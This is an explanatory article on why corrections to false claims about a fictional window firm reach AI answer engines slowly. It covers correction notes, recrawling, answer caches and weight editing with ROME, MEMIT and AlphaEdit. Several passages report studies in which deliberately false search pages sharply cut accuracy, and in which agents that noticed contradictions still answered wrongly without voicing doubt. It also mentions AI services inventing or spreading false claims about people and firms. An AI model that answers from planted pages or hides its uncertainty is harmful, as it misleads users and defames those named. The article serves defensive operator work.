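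These experiments supplied false sentences, whereas a correction note is true, but the conflict between the supplied text and what the model has learned is much the same when the model has learned a falsehood. The results are encouraging for Quellmere, which few people have written about. They are less encouraging for a celebrity with a widely repeated rumour, or for a customer who has already received the accusation and asks a follow-up question in the same conversation.

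Learned beliefs seem to matter less when a model only has to restate supplied data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into text, and the texts based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. When another model judged the texts, the gap was three to four times as large, which would still be small.

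A false page among the search results is a more serious obstacle. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of 144 questions correctly when given the evidence it needed. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 64.6%. With a mixture of outdated, irrelevant and deliberately false pages, accuracy fell to 43.1%, and to 34.0% when the web addresses were hidden. Swapping the source labels between true and false pages, without changing their content, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, and swapping dates on outdated pages lowered it by 7.3. A correction note should therefore carry a date and a recognisable source. Excluding the false page would be safer still, because it would no longer contradict the note.

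Asking the model to screen the pages first is less reliable. In the 43.1% condition, screening raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy to 57.6% but lowered the accuracy of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, from 34.8% to 19.8%.

The operator also cannot count on the model to mention when the note and a page disagree. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which can search and use other tools over several steps. Giving the agents two contradictory passages instead of two consistent ones reduced accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in every setup with results. Some agents noticed a conflict while working, then gave a wrong answer without expressing any doubt. An added instruction often made them more open about uncertainty but less accurate.

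The note probably works best before the retrieved pages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that seven models consistently favoured earlier evidence. Hu and colleagues saw no significant effect of position when they tested GPT-5.4-mini with outdated pages, so the advantage may be small, but putting the note first takes no extra work.

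Wording matters too. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented false statements to 18 open models in 19 styles. Commands such as "Remember that..." and appeals to an authority were among the most persuasive, while "might be" and reports of someone's belief were among the least. Before anyone has checked the notice, the honest wording is "Quellmere's owner disputes this", which resembles the kind of statement that models tend to disregard. A firmer note needs the evidence that the register entry is supposed to contain. The larger models in the experiment also tended to follow supplied statements less than the smaller ones, so an operator has to test its notes again when it changes models.

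*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three criteria for such tests. Reliability means the direct question, "Is Quellmere's director a convicted fraudster?", gets the corrected answer. Generality extends this to rewordings and to questions that depend on the same fact, such as whether the director has ever been in prison. Specificity means unrelated answers, such as those about the real conviction in Cork, stay the same. A note that only states "the Quellmere fraud story is false" could pass the first two tests and fail the third.

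## How long does a corrected web page take to change the answer?

Suppose the local news site that misreported Quellmere Windows as insolvent corrects its article on 22 March. Customers may still get the old story from an answer engine, because the engine uses a copy that a crawler made earlier. The correction may reach the answers within a day or take several weeks, and some corrections never reach them.

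### From the publisher's edit to a new answer

A crawler first has to revisit the article, and it may have no signal that the text has changed. In *IndexNow*, Madhavan, a product manager at Microsoft's search engine Bing, writes that even the smartest crawling is a kind of guessing. Madhavan explains that crawlers keep returning to pages that haven't changed, while billions of rarely updated pages are hard to keep up with. Many sites don't supply a machine-readable date for the last change, and a page that has been crawled only a few times offers little basis for predicting when it will change. An old story on a local news site may well have both problems.

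If the crawler visits a page at regular intervals and the edit falls at a random point between two visits, the average wait is half the interval. For a page crawled every 30 days, the wait is 15 days on average and 30 at most. If people ask 200 questions a day about Quellmere and 30% of the answers contain the false claim, a 15-day wait produces 900 false answers.

After the crawl, software extracts the text, splits it into passages and stores them in a form that the engine can search quickly. Microsoft Bing's *Evolving role of the index* warns that these steps can distort a page's substance in ways that no ranking signal reveals. Newspaper corrections are especially easy to distort, because an editor may leave the article unchanged and add a note at the end. After the split, one passage still reports the insolvency, while the note is in another passage and mentions only an error in "an earlier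 version". Rewriting the headline and opening paragraph removes the false passage.

The new passages then have to replace the old ones in every copy of the index. When a customer next asks about Quellmere, the rewritten article is ranked against the other pages that match the engine's queries, and it may rank lower than before because it is now a weaker match for "Quellmere insolvency". If it was the only page with the claim, the lower rank doesn't matter, because the false text is no longer in the index. If other pages repeat the claim, the engine has to retrieve the correction, select the right passage from it and use that passage over the others. Even then, the model may answer from its training data instead, or the operator may still be showing a stored answer.

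### Live pages and stored copies

Some engines open web pages while they answer, so a correction doesn't have to wait for a recrawl. ChatGPT can do this, but OpenAI also offers an "offline web search" setting that limits it to pages OpenAI has already indexed or stored. According to OpenAI's description, as reproduced by the search-industry news site Search Engine Roundtable, the stored pages can be out of date. How often OpenAI refreshes a page depends on the site, its popularity, the crawler's access to it and other technical factors, and the results may not show when OpenAI stored the page.

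A customer using this setting could read in May that Quellmere is insolvent, with no sign that the information dates from March. Pasting in the address of the corrected article may not help, because ChatGPT can open the article only if OpenAI has a copy, and that copy may predate the correction.

Live fetching doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The engine usually has to search an index to decide which pages to open. It gets the corrected text if it opens the news article, but it can still repeat the claim if it opens a different page or relies on the short extract in the search results.

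A publisher can follow part of this process in its server logs. *How Fast Do LLMs Learn New Facts?*, an account by the content-marketing firm Express Writers of an experiment on its own website, describes three OpenAI programs that visit sites. OAI-SearchBot supports ChatGPT's search, GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use for training, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages after certain user actions. A visit from OAI-SearchBot after 22 March would show that OpenAI had requested the rewritten article, but not that any answer used it. A visit from GPTBot might show the same thing, since OpenAI may use one crawl for both search and training if the site admits both programs.

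### What Google, Bing and OpenAI offer

The news site's publisher can ask Google to recrawl the article. Google says crawling takes a few days to a few weeks, limits the number of requests, and warns that repeated requests for the same page won't speed it up. An older guide, Google's *AI features and your website*, gave a wider range of several days to several months, depending on how often Google's systems determine that a page needs refreshing. The publisher can check progress with Google's URL Inspection tool, which shows the version of the page the crawler received.

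Only someone who manages the site can request a recrawl, so Quellmere's owner needs the publisher's help to get one. The owner can use Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* without that help, since it is meant for people who don't own the page, but only after the page has disappeared or the publisher has deleted the important text. The owner submits the page's address and, if the page still exists, a word or two from the old search snippet (the extract under a search result) that no longer appear on the page. Processing can take a few days. If Google approves the request, it removes the snippet until its crawler next visits the page. A page with several addresses needs a separate request for each, and Google's example is a blog post with four.

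Google describes what the tool does to search results but doesn't promise any effect on AI Overviews. According to Google's guide for website owners, a page must be eligible for a snippet to appear in Google's generative features. Removing the snippet might therefore also keep the old text out of an Overview, but the owner would have to test that.

A refusal can help locate the error. Google's *Denials for refresh outdated content or SafeSearch label requests* explains that Google rejects a request if the old text is still on the live page, which means the publisher still has to correct the page. Google also rejects a request if the text is already missing from its copy of the page. If an Overview still reports the insolvency after this second kind of refusal, it is probably drawing on another page, a stored answer or the model's weights.

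Google's most specific timeline for removing content from its AI features applies when a publisher withdraws the material completely rather than correcting it. Google's *Search generative AI control* describes a setting that stops Google from using a site, or part of one, in these features. Google excludes the content within one to two days after the setting goes live, although some content takes longer because of caching and the time changes take to spread across Google's systems. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported in September that the control had become available worldwide.

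A newspaper would hesitate to use it over one article about a window firm, because everything in that part of the site would lose its links and traffic from AI answers. Copies of the story on other sites would also remain available. Still, the figure is a useful benchmark, because Google takes a day or two to carry out even an explicit instruction from the site's owner.

Microsoft promotes IndexNow, a protocol that lets a website notify search engines of an edit immediately. The site sends one engine the address of the new, changed or deleted page, with a key that proves control of the site, and that engine shares the notice with the other participants. Ordinary crawling can take days or weeks to discover a change, according to IndexNow's *FAQ*. The FAQ lists Amazon, Bing, Naver, Seznam.cz, Yandex and Yep as participants, but not Google. WordPress and many other publishing systems support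 the protocol directly or through a plugin, so a small news site may already be sending these notices.

After receiving the notice, each engine still decides whether to crawl the page, based on its schedule, its quota for the site and how it rates the page's quality. Microsoft Bing's *Take control of your SEO game with real-time indexing* says that Bing generally gives submitted pages priority but that changes may take time to show. According to Madhavan, half of the newly indexed pages that people click on in Bing came through IndexNow. This is good evidence that Bing uses the notices, but the figure covers only pages new to the index and doesn't show how long Bing takes to pick up an edit to an old page.

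Microsoft Bing's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* recommends IndexNow for keeping AI answers current as well. Bing's *Keeping Content Discoverable with Sitemaps in AI Powered Search* also asks publishers to include an accurate date of last modification in their sitemap, the file that lists a site's pages. If an editor rewrites the Quellmere story without updating that date, the crawler can't tell from the sitemap that the page has changed.

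Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* directs people to a Content Removal Tool when text deleted from a website still appears in Bing. The tool accepts requests about outdated stored copies. But in *Bing Webmaster Content Removal Tool not working*, a post on Microsoft's forum, synchropsy (2025) complained that personal information remained in Bing's results after a website's owner had deleted the pages. The tool asked for a word that was in Bing's stored copy but no longer on the page, then rejected every such word the user entered.

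OpenAI tells publishers that its search can take about 24 hours to adjust to a change in a site's robots.txt, the file that sets which pages crawlers may visit. That figure is for changes in permissions, and an edited article may take longer to affect answers. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, a site has to allow the crawler OAI-SearchBot for its content to appear in ChatGPT's summaries, so a newspaper that blocks the crawler to remove an error also withholds its correction. If OpenAI gets a blocked page's address elsewhere, it may still show the link and title in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, and a headline like "Window firm Quellmere insolvent" would repeat the claim.

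### How fast new information has reached answers

Academic studies of answer engines have focused on which pages the engines cite and how much the answers vary. Most figures on timing come from marketing firms that sell help with appearing in AI answers. These firms benefit if clients believe the delays can be measured and managed.

The best documented of these tests is Seer Interactive's *How Fast Does AI Learn?* (2026), which tracked AI answers about a sports injury. On 30 January 2026, a week before the Winter Olympics, the skier Lindsey Vonn crashed in Crans-Montana, Switzerland, and ruptured a knee ligament. The test put 11 questions to seven AI services between 25 January and 6 February and scored 361 answers from 0 (no knowledge of the crash) to 3 (accurate details). All 78 answers from before the crash scored 0.

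On the day of the crash, Perplexity averaged 2.0, AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode each averaged 1.5, and Gemini averaged 1.2. By the next day, all four averaged between 2.6 and 2.9. ChatGPT's answers on 31 January, the only later date on which Seer Interactive collected them, also mentioned the crash. Claude and Meta AI, which answered without web access, averaged below 0.1 over the following week. Some of Meta AI's answers still described Vonn as retired since 2019.

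This shows that news can enter answers within hours, but a famous skier's crash was a far easier case than a correction about Quellmere. News sites around the world covered the crash at once, so it was easy for an engine to find. The crash was also a new fact, so the test did not examine whether an engine would stop repeating an old falsehood. The wording of the question mattered too. Perplexity and AI Overviews scored 0 on a question about a recovery routine after knee surgery because they used older material. Similarly, "Is Quellmere insolvent?" might bring up the corrected article while "Should I pay Quellmere a deposit?" brings up something older.

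There may be no AI Overview to test in the first few days after a search starts trending. Grossman and colleagues got an Overview for 4.8% of searches that had started trending within the previous five days, compared with 12.7% of those that had been trending for longer. The subject of a false claim who sees no Overview on the first morning could still find the claim in one the following week.

Express Writers came closer to testing a correction. The firm had changed owners, and five AI assistants still described the old ownership. It published a page with the current facts and a "canary", a sentence written only for the test. If an answer repeated the canary word for word, that would show it had drawn on the page. About six weeks later, all three answers from assistants with web access gave the current facts, while all five from models without it gave the old ones. No answer repeated the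 canary.

The web-enabled answers cited the new page alongside the business directories Crunchbase and LinkedIn, which had the same facts, so the new page may have contributed little. The answers were checked only once, at six weeks, so the change could have happened at any time since publication. There were also only three answers. Even if all three had come from one engine, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it repeats the false claim would be 63%.

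Text and links have sometimes stayed in Google's AI Overviews after disappearing from ordinary results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (2024) collected examples from search consultants. In one, a site had blocked Google's crawler, and its text was gone from the ordinary results but still appeared in an Overview, then disappeared about 24 hours later. In another, Google had penalised a site and removed it from the ordinary results, but an Overview kept linking to it until later that day. Nobody recorded when these lags began, so the full delays may have been longer, and Google may have changed its systems since 2024. The examples still give Quellmere's owner a good reason to check the Overview as well as the links below it.

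*Edit-to-recitation latency* (Ho, 2026), an article by a search-marketing firm, reports a median of 11 days for an edit to reach an AI Overview, based on edits the firm says it tracked on 19 client sites. The article doesn't name the sites, state how many edits the firm made or publish any data, so readers can't check the median or tell how far it applies to other sites. For a rarely visited page, Google's own range of a few days to a few weeks is a safer basis for planning.

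### Why the answer may stay the same

Local news travels, and other sites may have copied the insolvency story before the publisher corrected it. The claim can then survive until the engine has processed the last corrected copy. If k sites correct the story on the same day and a crawler visits each of them every T days at unrelated times, the average wait for the last visit is

T × k / (k + 1).

If the crawler visits each site every 30 days, the average wait is 15 days for one site and 25 days for all five sites to be revisited. The 25-day figure also assumes that all five publishers correct their pages, but an abandoned blog or an automated copying site may never do so. A publisher's own site can also hold duplicates, such as a print version or a copy at an old address. Microsoft Bing warns that having several versions of a page can lead search engines to show an outdated one.

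Old pages can outweigh a newer, accurate one. Collaborada, a marketing blog, asked Google in June 2025 whether the website builder Squarespace supported AMP, a format for fast-loading mobile pages. Squarespace had dropped AMP four months earlier, and the blog had an accurate article that ranked well in ordinary results. The AI Overview answered yes, citing outdated sources. The blog reported the error, and about a week later the Overview changed and cited Squarespace's own list of discontinued features. It then kept switching between the old answer and the new one.

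Collaborada wanted its own article to be the source, and a single case can't show that its report caused the change. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Mode all answered correctly at the time and cited the blog's article. The accurate page was therefore available to two other Google services while the Overview did not use it, so a slow crawler was evidently not the problem. The partial correction was also poor, because it began with "Yes" and then explained that Squarespace had discontinued the feature. A hurried reader could easily have come away with the wrong answer.

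Answer engines may keep citing a false story long after it is published. Law (2025), in *New Study*, analysed about 17 million citations for Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. The pages that AI assistants cited were 2.9 years old on average, about a year younger than the pages in Google's ordinary results. AI Overviews, however, cited pages about as old as those in the ordinary results. A few very old pages can raise an average, so many cited pages may be much newer. Even so, Quellmere's owner can't count on answer engines to stop citing a March article by the summer.

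A correction may also appear on a site that a particular engine doesn't use. Grossman and colleagues found that an AI Overview and the ordinary Google results for the same query shared on average only 18% of their combined sources. Overviews and Gemini shared 11%, although Google runs both. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that Google Search and the Overviews did use, including the BBC, Reuters and CNN. All 21 block Google-Extended, the control sites use to keep their content out of Gemini's training and search-based answers. If Reuters ran a prominent correction about Quellmere, Gemini could still miss it and retrieve the original error from a small site with no such block.

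Overviews can use those publishers' pages but cite them less often than ordinary search does. They also rely less on popular sites in general. The top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search and 40.0% in Overviews. A correction in a national newspaper may therefore be less likely to displace an error from a minor site in Overviews than the correction's ranking in ordinary search would suggest.

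If the engine retrieves both versions, it has to handle the contradiction. Microsoft Bing argues that an index for AI answers should detect such conflicts, because a system that silently picks one source may confidently give the wrong answer. Bing also considers declining to answer a valid result when the evidence is out of date or contradictory. For Quellmere, an answer that mentions both the insolvency report and its correction would at least let customers judge, though some would probably still remember the word "insolvent".

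The correction can introduce a new mistake. Suppose the court notice was really about another company, and the rewritten article names both firms to clear up the confusion. If it mentions Quellmere Windows, the other company and an insolvency within two sentences, the model could confuse the firms again. A separate sentence stating that Quellmere Windows is trading normally would be harder to misread.

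Recrawl requests and removal tools are useless against a merger or an invented claim, because there is no false page to correct. The owner can publish a denial, but search engines may be slow to crawl and index a new page. The page that Express Writers published took 16 days to appear in Google's results. When the firm checked in mid-July, Google had crawled its homepage that day but had not crawled the new page for about 27 days. Quellmere's denial would probably reach Google's index sooner on the company's homepage than on a new page.

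## How long do stored answers outlast a correction?

Even after the corrected insolvency story has reached the index, a customer who asks about Quellmere Windows may still get the old answer if the operator has stored it and shows it again without running a new search.

Operators store answers to save money and time. According to *Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2025), running a language model costs orders of magnitude more than a conventional web query, and more than 30% of the questions people ask these models are similar in meaning. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, note that searching, downloading pages and generating a new answer routinely take more than three seconds in total. In their simulation, returning a stored answer takes five milliseconds.

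### Exact matches, similar questions and saved computation

An exact-match cache returns a stored answer only if the new request is identical to an old one. Cloudflare's *Caching* describes one that developers can place between their services and a model. The cache converts the whole request into a short code and looks for a stored entry with that code, so "Is Quellmere Windows trustworthy?" and "Is Quellmere trustworthy?" get separate answers.

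A semantic cache also reuses an answer for a similar question. It represents the meaning of each question as a list of numbers, finds the stored question with the closest list, and returns the stored answer if the two are similar enough. The threshold for similarity is hard to set. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Can my dog have honey?" and "What's the word on my dog having honey?", which mean the same thing but can fall below a cautious threshold. A looser threshold would accept that pair, along with some pairs that mean different things.

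For Quellmere, a wrong match could be worse than an outdated answer. Suppose the cache holds an accurate answer about the convicted director of the Cork firm, and a customer asks about the director of Quellmere Windows. If the cache treats the questions as equivalent, it returns the answer about the convicted director, even though the index and the model made no error. Mansoor and colleagues collected 20 pairs of similar questions about different things, such as the prices of two iPhone models. A cache that relied on similarity alone would have reused the answer in all 20 cases. Comparing the names in the two questions prevented reuse in 15 of them.

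A prompt cache shouldn't delay a correction, because it stores the model's intermediate calculations for the opening part of an input, not answers. The model still generates a new response each time. On its recent models, OpenAI keeps these calculations for at least 30 minutes by default, or at least 12 hours if the developer pays more, but these periods don't measure how long a false answer lasts. The model can reuse the calculations only where the opening text matches exactly, so a new correction note or a rewritten article makes them unusable from that point on.

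### When a stored answer expires

The simplest rule is to give each stored answer a fixed lifetime. Cloudflare lets developers set it anywhere from 60 seconds to one month. Once it expires, the next request goes to the model and the cache stores the new answer.

Suppose the publisher corrects the insolvency story on day 0, the index takes 3 days to update and the operator stores answers for 1 day. For simplicity, suppose also that every answer generated from the old article repeats the claim. A customer who asks just before the index changes gets a false answer, and the cache can keep showing it for another day:

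longest delay = index delay + storage time = 3 + 1 = 4 days.

The operator can avoid the last day of delay by purging the cache, which means deleting entries before they expire. But a purge on day 1 doesn't help, because the engine will retrieve the old article for the next customer's question and cache the claim again.

| What the operator does | Latest day a false answer can appear |
|---|---|
| Stores answers for 1 day | 4 |
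| Stores answers for 1 day and purges on day 1 | 4 |
| Stores answers for 1 day and purges as soon as the index changes | 3 |
| Renews the 1-day lifetime at every use | No fixed limit |
| Renews it at every use, up to 7 days in total | 10 |

Renewal keeps popular answers available, which is also why it is risky. Anderson, Luo and Smith, in *Cache in-memory in ASP.NET Core*, a Microsoft guide for web developers, warn that an item with only this kind of expiry may never expire, and recommend adding a fixed limit. If customers use a stored answer λ times a day at random moments, and each use renews it for T days, the average time until it lapses is

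(e^(λT) − 1) / λ.

If each use renews a stored answer for one day, an answer that customers use once a day lasts 1.7 days on average. At five uses a day it lasts about a month, and at ten uses a day it lasts about six years.

ServiceNow's *Caching for Now Assist Q&A Genius Results* describes a rule of this kind in a workplace search product. If a company turns on the product's semantic cache, a daily job deletes answers that nobody has used for seven days. By the same formula, an answer with one use a day would last about three years. Administrators can also pin an answer to exempt it from the purge.

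A cache also makes the number of people who see a false claim vary more from day to day. Suppose 30% of newly generated answers contain the accusation against Quellmere's director, and 100 customers a day ask the same question. Without a cache, about 30 of them see the accusation each day. With a one-day cache, all 100 get the same answer, so they all see the accusation on about 30% of days and none see it on the rest, although the long-run average is unchanged.

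More careful systems estimate whether an answer has gone out of date before they reuse it. Mansoor and colleagues simulated this with about 31,000 questions and copies of real web pages saved at intervals. When the cache used a fixed lifetime for each type of topic, 14.9% of the answers it reused after 24 hours drew on a page that had since changed. A language model classified only 34% of a sample of 396 changes as making the stored answer wrong. Reusing an answer only when the estimated risk was below 10% lowered the share drawing on changed pages from 14.9% to 3.3%. A trained version of the estimate lowered it to 0.1%, but allowed far fewer answers to be reused on sets of questions unlike those in its training.

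The risk estimate is based on the type of topic, and Mansoor and colleagues class company facts as slow to change. Under their simpler formula, an engine could reuse an answer about Quellmere for about 39 hours. A newspaper correction is a sudden change to a page that normally stays the same, so the formula can't predict it. The operator has to purge the answer when the notice or the new version of the page arrives.

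### Finding every stored copy of one claim

To purge one claim, the operator has to find every stored answer that contains it. Searching the stored questions for "Quellmere" can miss some, because an answer to "Who fits windows near Leeds?" may include a warning about the firm. In a cache like Cloudflare's, the questions may not be searchable, because the code that identifies each entry can't be turned back into text.

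Searching the stored answers works better. The operator can delete every answer that names Quellmere without checking which ones are false, because the model can regenerate any that were deleted wrongly. A broad purge therefore does much less harm than a broad filter, which leaves customers without an answer. Emptying the whole cache is simpler, but every question would then go to the model at once.

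Mansoor and colleagues propose a design that records which pages went into each answer. After a publisher corrects an article, an operator with such records could find and delete all the answers that used it. The records wouldn't help with an invented fine, which has no source page, so the operator also needs a record of the people and companies that each answer names.

Some systems copy stored answers from one cache to another. Singh and colleagues report that large services typically combine a fixed store of vetted answers to common questions with a live cache of recent answers. They propose having a language model check near matches in the background and copy the vetted answer into the live cache under the new wording. If a vetted answer turns out to be false, deleting the original leaves those copies in place. ServiceNow's product also copies answers from its semantic cache into its exact-match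 cache, so a purge has to cover both. Anderson and colleagues warn that removing an entry by hand doesn't remove others created from it, and they describe a way to link entries so that one command removes the whole group.

A service that keeps answers in each server's memory also has to purge every server. Otherwise, whether a customer gets the old answer or the corrected one will depend on which server handles the question.

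Stored answers can also get past the quick measures that an operator applies within hours. A correction note goes into the model's input, so it doesn't affect answers the model has already generated. A filter stops a stored answer only if it checks the text each time the engine shows it. An operator that filters only new drafts has to purge the cache as soon as the filter is running. It can do this before the index is updated, because the filter keeps the claim out of new answers.

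### How often AI Overviews change

Google's AI Overviews are the case that outsiders have studied best. In *AI Overviews Change Every 2 Days (But Never Change Their Mind)*, Linehan reports an Ahrefs analysis of more than 43,000 search terms over a month, with at least 16 recorded Overviews for each. From one check to the next, the text changed 70% of the time, and a version lasted 2.15 days on average. Ahrefs didn't check every day, so the true rate of change is probably higher. About 46% of the cited pages changed between consecutive versions, as did 46% of the people, organisations and places in the Overviews that named any.

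Consecutive Overviews kept almost the same meaning, averaging 0.95 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The 2.15-day figure therefore doesn't show how long a false claim lasts, since an accusation can survive any number of rewordings. The 0.95 average doesn't show that individual claims are stable either, because it covers the whole text. A long Overview might score nearly as high after gaining or losing one sentence about a fraud conviction.

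Ahrefs tested whether Google stores the Overviews for popular searches. It found almost no relationship between a term's popularity and how often its Overview changed (a correlation of −0.014), and Linehan concludes that such storage is unlikely. Two Overviews for "renters insurance", captured two minutes apart, also differed. These results are fair evidence against a single stored answer that everyone sees for days. Google could still store an answer for an hour, which checks a day or more apart would miss, or store several versions of the same answer. The text was unchanged in about 30% of the comparisons. Some of those Overviews may have come from a cache, because a model that writes a new Overview each time would seldom produce the same long text twice.

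### What operators disclose about storage

The search engine DuckDuckGo has been unusually open about reusing answers. When it launched its answer feature, then called DuckAssist, it said an answer would appear automatically if the feature had already generated one for the topic, and otherwise the user could click a button to generate one. It did not say how long it would store answers. In the company podcast *Duck Tales* (2026), DuckDuckGo's founder describes crawling pages in real time to find an answer, so it is unclear whether the service still reuses old ones.

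Kagi's *FastGPT*, the guide to a paid answer service for developers, states that the service may return a cached answer unless the developer turns that option off. Cached answers are free, and Kagi doesn't state how long it keeps them. A tester can compare results with the cache on and off, which users of the large consumer services can't do.

Microsoft has patented a system of this kind, which stores a generated summary, shows it for sufficiently similar searches and updates it periodically from new results (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Generating and processing summaries of search results using a language model*). The patent does not show that Bing works this way or how often it would update a summary.

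No public evidence shows how long stored answers outlast a correction on the largest services. Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI have not published how long their consumer services keep finished answers, or whether they reuse them at all. OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching covers only saved computation, not finished answers. Search Engine Roundtable reported that AI Overviews still showed text or links that ordinary results had dropped, but either stored answers or a slower index could have caused the delays. Quellmere's owner can't tell which, and can't ask the operator to delete one stored answer without sending it a notice about the claim itself.

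### Copies outside the cache

Some copies of an answer survive even if the operator empties every cache. When a customer shares a link to a chat, the link shows the conversation as it was at that time, and correcting the engine later doesn't change it. A bot that replies on social media leaves a public post, as Grok did with a false claim about the campaign group Campact. The company that hosts the chat or post can delete it, but only after finding it.

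A false claim is harder to find in a user's saved memory. If ChatGPT has saved that a customer ruled out Quellmere because of the director's conviction, the accusation may still appear in that customer's answers long after it has disappeared from everyone else's. Tests in new, anonymous sessions would never detect this. The customer might also reopen the original chat, where the false answer is still part of the model's input.

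Operators can't control screenshots. Quellmere's owner can ask people to delete them or websites to take them down, but a screenshot in a private group chat may circulate for years without the owner knowing.

Web pages that repeat a false answer can bring the claim back into the engine after it has been corrected. Suppose ChatGPT invents the £80,000 fine and a blogger quotes it on day 2. The operator stops the claim on day 4 by correcting the model's response, and 300 varied test questions on day 5 produce no false answers. On day 20 a crawler reaches the blog, and the engine can now retrieve the post and cite it as a source for the fine. The owner then has to persuade the blogger to correct the post and wait for another crawl. In the meantime, the operator could catch the claim with an entry in its register of false claims.

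## Can an operator edit one false fact inside a model?

If a model's weights contain the £80,000 fine, correcting web pages or purging caches won't remove it, and filters and correction notes can only keep it out of some answers. Knowledge editing changes the weights to alter a trained model's response about one fact, without retraining the whole model. Computing the edit can take seconds, but making sure that it worked and broke nothing else is much harder.

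### Overwriting a stored fact

Many editing methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find out where a model recalls facts, they gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran each sentence normally, then with noise in place of the subject's name, then with the noise but with one of the model's original internal states restored. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. This suggested that the model's middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model processes its name.

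ROME treats part of such a layer as a lookup table. The subject's name produces a list of numbers, the key k\*, and a grid of weights W turns the key into another list, the value, which carries what the model has learned about the subject. ROME computes the key by averaging over short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model give the wanted answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Quellmere Windows is a". The edit replaces W with

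W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Λ is proportional to the gap between the wanted value and the value W currently gives. C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and it steers the change away from directions common among those keys.

A real key contains thousands of numbers, but an example with two shows how the edit works. Let W and C be the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is (1, 0) and the wanted value is (0, 1). Then Λ = (−1, 1), and W' has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

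The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), so the edit has succeeded. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with the edited key and still gives (0, 1). But a related subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) now gives (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). It received 60% of the change because its overlap with the edited key is 0.6.

This leakage could affect Quellmere Windows and the Cork firm, Quellmere Glazing. The engine merged them because their names are similar, and that similarity could also give them similar keys. An edit that clears one director might then change the answers about the other.

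A single edit had little effect on what the model said about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. In GPT-2 XL, the inserted statement became more probable than the true one in 100% of direct tests and 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

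ROME edits work in one direction only. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store knowledge and warned that it was not a practical method for large-scale use.

### Many edits, protected facts and separate memories

An operator with thousands of notices needs thousands of edits. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from ROME, computes a whole batch together and spreads the change over several layers. In each layer it looks for the change Δ that best fits the new facts and a sample of old ones:

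Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R holds the gaps between their wanted and current values, and C₀ is a weighted summary of the old keys. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MEMIT produced the wanted answer to 96.7% of direct questions and 89.7% of reworded ones. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, down slightly from 27.0% before editing. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row instead, the model gave 21.0% of the wanted answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%.

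MEMIT has to balance accuracy on new facts against damage to old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this trade-off by removing the part of each edit that would affect old facts. It does this with a projection P, computed from the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. If K₀ is the matrix of those keys and Δ is the edit before projection, then ΔPK₀ = 0, so the layer gives the same values for those keys as before.

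In the two-number example, suppose the operator wants to protect the related subject (0.6, 0.8). The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6), so the edit has to run along that line. Without a small term that AlphaEdit adds for stability, the new W' has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25).

| Key | Value before | After the ROME edit | After the edit that protects (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
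| (1, 0), the subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The edit no longer changes the related subject, but it does change the unrelated one because nobody listed it for protection. Protecting both would leave no direction for the edit.

A real layer has far more room, but few directions are completely free, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if the protected keys use it only slightly. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit disturbed the protected knowledge in Llama 3 8B, that the disturbance grew as edits accumulated, and that it was often greater than MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the protection also depends on a limited sample of keys. A sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts is unlikely to include an obscure fact such as who directs a window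 firm in Cork.

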